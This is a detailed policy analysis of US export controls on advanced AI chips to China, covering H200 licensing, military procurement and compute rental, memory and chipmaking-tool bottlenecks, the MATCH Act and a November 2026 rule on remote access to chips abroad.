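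Licence conditions are most useful against direct purchases, because BIS can refuse a named military buyer and Nvidia can refuse to supply a reseller it suspects. WireScreen found that controls led to failed tenders and supplier shortages, but also to more shell companies. These were part of a network of 374 suppliers that ranged from listed firms to companies with a single employee. An early CSET study found that nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify in PLA purchase records were American designs, and concluded that rules aimed at particular Chinese users would probably not be enough.

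### Renting computing power

In January 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month rental contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, to adapt AI models and train them by reinforcement learning. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, or roughly 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour if the servers ran continuously. No licensed H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by May, so if the supplier delivered these chips, they had entered China some other way or were in a data centre abroad.

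PLA units also rent computing time. In July 2024, one unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose operator could supply Nvidia V100s or A100s. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force signed a $2.8 million agreement for computing time with Paratera, a commercial supplier. Because the chips stay in a civilian data centre and the military sends in its jobs, WireScreen notes that there is "no shipment to interdict at the border".

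The January rule's conditions on remote users are meant to stop military institutes from renting chips through cloud companies, but they apply to a company such as Tencent only for the chips it buys under licence. They don't cover chips that were smuggled in or imported before the controls. Even a careful cloud company might not recognise a customer that was renting on behalf of a military institute.

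### Using a commercial model

The military can also use a finished model, and the conditions are weakest against this. They do not appear to stop an AI company from publishing a model it trained on licensed chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and a PLA unit can download these and run them on any suitable computer, including one with Chinese chips.

Over six months in 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement notices for tools built on DeepSeek. The platform that carried them posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private firms won most of the contracts. One of the largest winners, 100 Trust, builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors.

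McFaul and Bresnick cite one unit that wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, and another that wanted it to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system, linked to DeepSeek and other models, that could carry out "intelligent attack". Another notice concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

PLA researchers have doubts about these uses. Jamestown cites military experts who found that DeepSeek's smaller model sometimes proposed overly aggressive targets, while the larger one needed too much hardware for small drones. The notices do not show whether any project produced a working system.

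Controls can affect this route only by slowing the training of commercial models. McFaul and Bresnick consider that a strong reason to keep the controls, because companies, not the government, develop China's best models. But the H200 deliveries up to October 2026 probably added at most a few weeks of progress, and some military notices were for models small enough to run on one or two chips.

### Checking chips after delivery

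Suppose Alibaba receives 10,000 licensed H200s and BIS wants to know whether the PLA uses them. An American inspector would need China's cooperation to enter the data centre. The inspector could count the chips and check their serial numbers, but would learn little about what the chips had been used for, because processors do the same arithmetic for an advertising model and a radar model. Alibaba's customer records might help if they were complete and accurate.

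IAPS concluded that it is nearly impossible to verify who uses exported chips and for what, because chips can be moved undetected and American exporters cannot make Chinese cloud companies screen their customers. It also argued that military-civil fusion makes it unfeasible to separate H200 customers from the military. The first claim is stronger than the second. A chip that reports its location, as some members of Congress want, could at least reveal that it had left Alibaba's data centre, but not whose jobs it ran there.

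Checks before delivery have also been weak. The New York Times reported that its reporters found the listed office of New Matrix, an approved company, empty, and that the company's owners had ties to a private equity fund that Washington blacklisted in 2024. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to enforce the licence terms.

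### How much computing power the military needs

Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them to build up its forces. When BIS introduced its broad controls in October 2022, analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post likewise expected no immediate effect on the Chinese military. The hundreds of tenders for American hardware show that PLA units want it, contrary to what Huang suggests, though he may still be right that they do not need it.

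Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the PLA's total demand for compute, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot show the scale of its use of American chips. As a rough calculation, IAPS's figure for DeepSeek implies that one H200 can serve about 8,000 light users a month, so 250 chips would serve all of the PLA's roughly two million active members. If each of them used a hundred times as much, the PLA would need 25,000 chips. That is less than 1 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China, which is close to a colleague's separate count of chips supplied.

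The calculation leaves out simulation, sensor analysis and the training of military models. But even the $55 million for the defence university cluster would have bought only about 2,000 H200s at $27,000 each. If the military tried to train its own leading model, it would need far more, perhaps 100,000 chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China has enough chips for a training run of that size if it concentrates them.

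China's ability to concentrate chips on priority projects is the best reason to expect that controls hurt commercial users first. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China can supply individual high-priority projects despite its chip shortage, which instead limits how many companies can compete and how widely they can deploy their models. If Beijing treats the PLA as a priority, the PLA gets its chips with or without a concession, and the additional H200s go to lower-priority companies.

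Bresnick (2026) notes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that computer vision, which the PLA wants for spotting targets, often does not need advanced chips, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect stricter export controls to cripple all Chinese military AI. He still favours stricter controls to give the Pentagon more time, because fusing data from many sensors and running large language models do need advanced compute.

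His case becomes stronger if the PLA moves from small trials to AI agents that work around the clock for thousands of units. The military's needs could then compete with those of Alibaba or Tencent, and imported chips would matter to it directly. The tenders published so far have small budgets and short deadlines, and do not show demand on that scale.

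## What Washington did not concede: Blackwell chips, memory and chipmaking tools

The H200 licences offered Chinese companies a limited number of finished chips. Washington refused other concessions that would have helped China more. Nvidia wanted to sell China a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, and Beijing wanted foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Huawei's chips. Washington also kept its controls on chipmaking tools, although China could still buy many tools from Dutch and Japanese companies.

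### The B30A

On 11 August 2025, the day he confirmed the H20 revenue share, President Trump ruled out a deal with China over Nvidia's best Blackwell chip but said he might allow a weaker version with "30% to 50%" taken off, according to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia's B30A Could Destroy the U.S. AI Advantage*. Nvidia was already planning such a chip, which press reports called the B30A.

Nvidia's top chip, the B300, has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, and cost about half as much. Two linked B30As could therefore match one B300 for roughly the same price. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. The H20 was much poorer value for training.

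Nvidia lobbied to sell the B30A to China. Supporters could argue, as they had for the H20, that American chips would take customers from Huawei. China's refusal of the H20 that autumn gave them another reason to offer a better chip. IFP answered that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and that Beijing might be refusing weaker chips to gain leverage to obtain the B30A.

Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at RAND, called the proposed sale a "drastic and unprecedented weakening of export controls". In a comment collected in the LessWrong post *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the sale would surrender America's greatest advantage in AI.

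The administration decided against the sale in November 2025, and Trump said that nobody "other than the United States" would have the most advanced chips. A month later he approved the H200. The table compares the two chips, using the same method as the estimates of H200 sales. The row for 890,000 chips applies the H200's estimated export cap to both chips.

| | B30A | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 30,000 | about 15,800 |
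| Memory bandwidth | about 4 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| Extra cost of matching a B300 training cluster | 20% | 50% |
| American lead in 2026 compute, IFP's mildest scenario for large sales | 4.0 times | 4.0 times (8-bit) or 6.7 times (4-bit) |
| American lead, IFP's most aggressive scenario | China leads by 1.1 times | 1.3 times (8-bit) or 2.1 times (4-bit) |
| American lead if China buys 890,000 chips | about 8 times | about 13 times |

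Selling China the H200 appears to reduce the American lead less than selling it the B30A, although IFP's mildest scenarios give a lead of 4.0 times for both chips. The H200 figure also includes smuggled Blackwell chips, which Chinese buyers would have less reason to seek if they could buy B30As legally. If smuggling came to 4 percent of American output, as IFP assumed in its October report, removing it from the H200 scenario would raise the lead to about 5 times. The difference between the two chips' effects would grow if companies learned to use 4-bit arithmetic, because the B30A can calculate in that format and the H200 cannot.

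The B30A would be better than the H200 for training, but the H200 is better for inference because it can read its memory faster. By refusing the B30A while licensing the H200, Washington held China back more in training models than in running finished ones.

Trump reopened the question of selling Blackwell chips to China in November 2026, during the summit in Shenzhen. He told Fox News that in two or three years he would say, "go ahead. You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else." The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* noted that his term ends in January 2029, so only the two-year date falls within it. If he signed the AI OVERWATCH Act this December, its 18-month ban would expire in mid-2028, before either date.

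A chip's value to China depends more on what Huawei can make than on whether American companies have something newer, which is Trump's test for when a chip is safe to sell. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so a Blackwell sold in late 2028 could still match or beat the best Chinese chip.

### China's request for memory

Chinese officials told experts in Washington in the summer of 2025 that they wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal, the Financial Times reported that August. The request came before a possible summit between Trump and Xi, according to Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025), which carried the Financial Times report. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quoted an unnamed insider who said that relaxing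 the controls "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

Neither government's account of the Busan deal mentions memory, and BIS has announced no loosening since. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed people, but the request fits Huawei's needs. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

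An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so whichever runs short limits output. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two processor dies and about eight HBM stacks. The following example uses forecasts for 2026 and ignores any stockpiles:

1. **Processors.** Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies across its Ascend line, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That is enough for 800,000 chips of the 910C type.
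2. **Memory.** SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, to produce 2 million HBM stacks, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. That is enough for 250,000 chips.
3. **Output.** Huawei can finish only 250,000 chips, and 1.1 million dies have no memory to go with them.
4. **Effect of a concession.** If Washington let Huawei buy the missing 4.4 million stacks abroad, it could finish another 550,000 chips. At a fifth of a B300 each, they would add 110,000 B300-equivalents, as much as about 420,000 H200s.

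A memory concession on that scale would therefore be equivalent to nearly half of the estimated H200 cap. American officials might overlook it more easily because no finished AI chip would cross the border.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by drawing on old stock. Chinese buyers accumulated 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, The Decoder reported. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between Washington's announcement of the HBM controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. Those 7 million are enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or about 175,000 B300-equivalents, which is three-quarters of the compute that the full H200 cap would allow.

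SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, but Huawei reportedly shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. If the older 910B, which has one processor die, needs four memory stacks, those shipments used between 2.3 million and 4.6 million stacks. Even the lower figure exceeds CXMT's forecast output for the whole year. Some of the chips were newer models that may need a different number of stacks, but probably either the stockpile lasted longer than expected or Huawei found other suppliers.

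Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei ships chips with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked.

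SK hynix's yield is about 70 percent, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian technology site CNews. CXMT would get less than half as much usable memory from the same number of production starts. Reuters also reported that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised prices by 20 to 50 percent in September as HBM became scarce and expensive.

### What Huawei and SMIC produce

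Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output differ by a factor of more than three, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about memory and which chips Huawei is selling.

| Basis of the estimate for 2026 | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|
| IFP: 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could equip (275,000) | 55,000 |
| SemiAnalysis: production forecast | 62,000 |
| Bloomberg: production forecast of up to 1.6 million dies | 160,000 |
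| Epoch AI: less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute output | under about 170,000 |
| Reported shipments in the first half, doubled | 114,000–229,000 |

The Epoch AI row applies its percentage to IFP's forecast of the chips Nvidia would add in 2026. The shipment figures reach 229,000 only if every chip Huawei sold was a 910C. If every chip were instead the newer Ascend 950, which Epoch AI rates at roughly half an H100, the year's total would be about 150,000. Output between 110,000 and 170,000 fits most of the evidence, and SemiAnalysis's forecast now looks too low.

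Some of this output does not come from Chinese factories. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies for Huawei's chips, partly through the shell-company purchases that Moolenaar described. In October 2025 IFP wrote that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC processors and Korean memory. Chinese factories have since taken on more of the work, and SMIC now makes processors for the Ascend 950.

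SMIC was due to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Each wafer, a silicon disc on which a factory prints many dies at once, has room for roughly 80 dies of the size Huawei uses. If 40 percent of them work, making 1.6 million good dies takes 50,000 wafers, or about a month of SMIC's advanced capacity. At the yields of 5 to 20 percent that IFP reported for Ascend chips in 2025, it takes two to eight months. SMIC also makes phone processors on these lines, but it could probably still make more AI processors than Chinese memory companies can supply with HBM.

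### Lithography and the limits of older machines

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask and focuses the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its best models, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

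The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to the best DUV models. Chinese factories responded by buying more than $13 billion worth of the DUV machines they could still get between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340 machines in Chinese factories, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

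SMIC makes AI processors on DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so fewer dies work. Industry insiders put the yield at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

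According to The Decoder, Beijing pressed for memory chips in the 2025 trade talks, but not for lithography tools. It may have seen less need to bargain for tools because Chinese companies were already buying many of them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington had not substantively updated its controls on chips or chipmaking equipment since December 2024, after revising them annually under President Biden. The Trump administration made no formal concession on tools, but leaving the rules unchanged let Chinese factories keep expanding.

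### Selling chips and selling the means to make them

Feith, who wants tighter controls, told senators in June 2026 that finished chips give China compute now, while chipmaking tools let it make advanced chips in the future. Selling tools raises the amount of compute China can produce every year, whereas a chip sale adds to its stock only once.

Suppose a concession let SMIC buy enough equipment to process an extra 1,000 wafers a month for AI chips. With 80 dies per wafer and a 40 percent yield, that would produce 32,000 good dies a month, enough for 16,000 chips of the 910C type, or about 38,000 B300-equivalents a year. Within seven months, the added computing power would exceed that of the roughly 80,000 H200s Nvidia had delivered by late October. Within about six years, it would match the H200 cap of 230,000 B300-equivalents. At a yield of 12.5 percent, the middle of IFP's 2025 range,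 matching the deliveries would take nearly two years and matching the cap almost two decades.

This example assumes that SMIC has enough memory for the chips, which would need 1.5 million HBM stacks a year, three quarters of CXMT's forecast output. New tools for making processors would therefore add little to AI chip output until memory production grew. Memory makers also need advanced tools, and restrictions on them are one reason CXMT struggles to expand. A concession covering tools for both processor and memory factories would help China far more than one covering either alone.

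Tool sales also take longer to have an effect, because a factory has to install and tune the machines before it can produce chips in volume. A data centre can use an H200 as soon as it is connected. Chip sales are therefore the greater concern for the next year, and tool sales for 2030. The machines can also make newer designs as Huawei develops them, whereas an H200's design dates from 2024 and does not change.

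Chipmaking tools leave the seller's government with some leverage after delivery. Chipmakers rely on ASML for spare parts, software updates and repairs, so The Hague or Washington can still degrade a Chinese factory by stopping that service. Neither government can do much to an H200 already running in China.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, would use that leverage. It would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools and require Washington to press its allies to do the same. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would be unable to make its own chips without these machines, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

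According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the April version had two main parts. The first banned exports of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, and the second set a presumption of denial for the factories of five Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong and Huawei). The same terms would automatically apply to their subsidiaries, so for these five companies the bill would close the gap that BIS reopened when it suspended the Affiliates Rule. The House committee dropped a ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers.

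The US bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible 90-day extension, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict tools that foreign companies make with American technology. BIS used this method in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

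Servicing is the largest difference between American and allied rules. The US bars American toolmakers such as Applied Materials from maintaining equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron can do this work. The original bill would have banned them from doing it. Eastland reported that the text congressional negotiators cleared for the defence package on 3 December would instead require companies to get American permission to service restricted tools.

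The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, IO+ reported, well above the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for servicing alone. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year, down from 29 percent in 2025. Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials depend on China for a larger share of their sales. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML's optics and lasers, would also lose business, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian report on Politico's coverage.

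Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that allies should agree on export controls. A senior European official told Politico that American officials had told Brussels the bill came from Congress and the administration had not wanted it. Senator Pete Ricketts, its lead sponsor, rejected changes that would protect European companies.

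The critics' best argument is that if ASML could not service the machines already in Chinese factories, a Chinese company might hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. A pseudonymous lithography specialist raised this possibility in an article carried by Hindustan Times. Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chipmaking tool market has already grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. ASML's sales in China also help pay for the research that keeps it ahead.

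These drawbacks are a stronger argument against a ban on servicing than against a ban on new sales. Replacing an immersion machine is much harder than repairing one, and no Chinese company has publicly confirmed using a domestic immersion machine in production. The softened text lets Washington allow some maintenance, which reduces the incentive to dismantle machines. A ban on new sales would still hurt makers of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, since China produces about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips on the same kind of equipment.

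ChinaTalk points out that the bill would also prevent any future administration from undoing the core controls on its own, so a president could not trade immersion machines for rare earths without a new law. In trade talks, a president could still bargain with servicing permits and with the judgement about whether allied controls were good enough.

Since senators moved in July to put the bill in the defence package, Beijing has called the proposed chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects the restrictions on tools to be "a pretty big red line for China", he said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Earlier in 2026 Beijing issued decrees that let it severely punish foreign firms for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, IO+ reported,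 so ASML could face punishment in China for obeying American law.

The warning is credible because China responded to the Affiliates Rule within ten days by announcing its widest rare-earth controls. But if Trump signs the defence bill in late December, the deadline for allies would fall in late May 2027, or late August with the extension. The truce expires on 10 January, so China would have to decide whether to renew it months before Washington could force ASML to stop selling.

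## The November 2026 rule on computing power rented abroad

The MATCH Act would take effect only after the truce's January deadline, but the Commerce Department tightened chip policy during the truce. On 16 November 2026, three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule on renting American chips abroad. Chinese companies had gained far more computing power by renting chips than from the H200s that Washington licensed.

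### Renting, buying through subsidiaries and smuggling

American rules already required a licence to send an advanced chip to China, or to a company headquartered there. They did not stop a Malaysian company from buying Nvidia's best chips, installing them in its data centre and renting them by the hour to a Chinese customer, who used them over a network. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

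Some Chinese companies went further and bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS issued guidance against this in May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *US closes loophole*. Smuggling differs from both practices because the chips themselves enter China in breach of the rules.

A subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur built about $3 billion worth of servers that went to data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a New York Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Two Singaporean companies, Megaspeed and Aolani, ran the data centres and rented capacity to customers including Alibaba and ByteDance.

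### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Nobody has a full count of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number from both ends of the trade. One estimate follows chips as they leave legitimate supply chains:

1. Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. It reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China.
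3. It then raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but it considered rates from 10 to 80 percent.

This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, but explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. The other relies on a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and in its low case for Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes that none did.

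The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed between 20 and 200 dealers, most of them selling between a few hundred and 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The overlap between the estimates is mildly reassuring, but both depend on the same kind of investigative reporting.

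Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median estimate, from Malaysia alone. In records that name the chips, C4ADS found only $13.4 million of Nvidia chips passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

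### Rented and smuggled shares of China's compute

IFP estimated what share of China's compute came from each channel, but press reports of its figures seem to conflict. Korea JoongAng Daily gave no date for them. *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, gave forecasts for the end of 2027, and Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* gave a forecast for each year. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported the underlying quantities.

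| Report of IFP's figures | Date | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea JoongAng Daily | not given | 24% | 22% |
| Singh | end of 2026 | a quarter | not given |
| ServerNews | 2026 | 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents (22%) | not given |
| Singh | end of 2027 | a third | not given |
| ServerNews | end of 2027 | 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32%) | not given |
| Hindustan Times | end of 2027 | nearly a third | 7% |

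The estimates of the rented share are consistent once they are sorted by date. The undated 24 percent figure almost certainly refers to 2026, and IFP expected the share to reach about a third a year later.

The different dates do not fully explain the gap between the two smuggled shares. If 22 percent also refers to 2026, China had about 1 million smuggled H100-equivalents, while 7 percent of the 2027 total is only about 600,000. A stock of chips does not shrink that quickly. The 7 percent may cover only chips smuggled during 2027, or IFP may have revised its model between the two reports. Epoch AI's figure of a third is higher than either because its total includes only chips inside China, not those rented abroad.

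A separate model in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share at about a fifth in November 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate, made before it changed its model, was more than a third. ChinaTalk put the rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to IFP's 1 million. Both figures exceed the estimated export cap of 890,000 H200s and are more than 12 times the roughly 80,000 H200s Nvidia had delivered by late October.

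Rented chips also matter disproportionately for training because they are in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed recent models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

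### What the rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, or 200 B300s, at 60,000 each, which would fill 25 servers.

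A training run of 10^26 operations on 760 H200s would take more than 12 years if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The same chips could serve about six million light users a month, based on IAPS's figure for DeepSeek. A Chinese company can therefore run a modest chatbot abroad without a licence but cannot train a leading model there. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports worldwide, would have exempted orders more than twice this size, according to WilmerHale. BIS never enforced that plan, and the new rule formally repeals it.

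BIS counts capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators, which would help it serve users but would be a poor way to train one large model.

A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later rents too many of them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and the rule presumes a violation if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information.

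Such checks can be difficult. CBS News and C4ADS reported that RiCloud AI, a Chinese-owned Nvidia partner based in the United States, had agreed to lease 300 B300 servers to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan. At eight chips per server, the servers would total 144 million TPP, 12 times the threshold.

One exception covers chips used only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social media companies do. It excludes any system that generates text, images, video or software, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States for now, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

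Separately, anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the quantity or use. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exports to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese customers.

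BIS will review both kinds of application case by case. For the five countries it will weigh national security, the quality of local export controls and cooperation with American enforcement. It has named no such factors for data centres that serve Chinese companies, as Legal 500 points out. That leaves officials free to refuse nearly all applications or to approve most of them without changing the rule.

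### Legal authority and the proposed laws

BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed that would extend the 2018 export-control law to cloud services. WilmerHale sees that support as a sign that BIS once thought it needed new powers. The government's best answer is that the rule licenses hardware, which the 2018 law plainly covers, and regulates how the owner uses it. In the rule's text, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

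BIS also asserted that its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. It told companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals contestable. These claims are a particular problem for operators that relied on BIS's earlier advice.

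Congress may settle part of the question, because the White House's additions to the AI OVERWATCH text would write some controls on renting into law. Congressional leaders have also approved a chip-tracking bill for the same defence package. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists the Chip Security Act among the pending proposals. Tracking would help against smuggling but do little about renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner says it is.

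### How the trade talks delayed the rule

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the rule for months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Trump's efforts to improve relations with Xi slowed it, as did advisers who were wary of commercial conflict with Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a less restrictive policy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer sided with Bessent.

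The newspaper relied partly on unnamed sources, but officials confirmed much of the dispute in public. Bessent said on television that the Commerce Department "has the pen", implying that it was holding up the rule. BIS then described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. On 16 November, Trump said of the split that one view was that "you don't want to insult China", and that neither view was right or wrong. BIS released the rule that day, hours before he left for Asia.

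Further delay had become harder to defend after the Republican Party lost ground in the midterm elections and Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia drew attention to the smuggling allegations against Megaspeed. Bessent told CNBC that several agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Without the scandal, the rule might well not have come until after the summit.

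The delay gave Chinese companies more time to rent chips. Nobody has published an estimate of the delay's effect, but IFP's forecast implies that rented capacity would have grown by about 150,000 H100-equivalents a month during 2027. One month of that growth would add nearly twice as much compute as all the H200s delivered by late October.

### The Shenzhen meeting and Beijing's response

On 17 November China's commerce ministry said that if Washington persisted, China would "take countermeasures to firmly safeguard its sovereignty, security and development interests". It also asked for talks and complained that the rule broke understandings between the two presidents (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). Neither government's published account of the Busan truce mentions rented computing power, so the complaint probably refers to an unwritten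 expectation that neither side would add major new restrictions.

The rule took effect on the day set for the Shenzhen summit. Bessent planned to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng there to discuss AI safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct channel for AI emergencies. American officials said export controls were not open to negotiation, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expected Chinese officials to raise them anyway. Trump was not expected to raise the Nvidia affair with Xi, though an official said Bessent would raise it in his own meetings.

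China could easily have retaliated without announcing any new restriction, by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension into January. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets.

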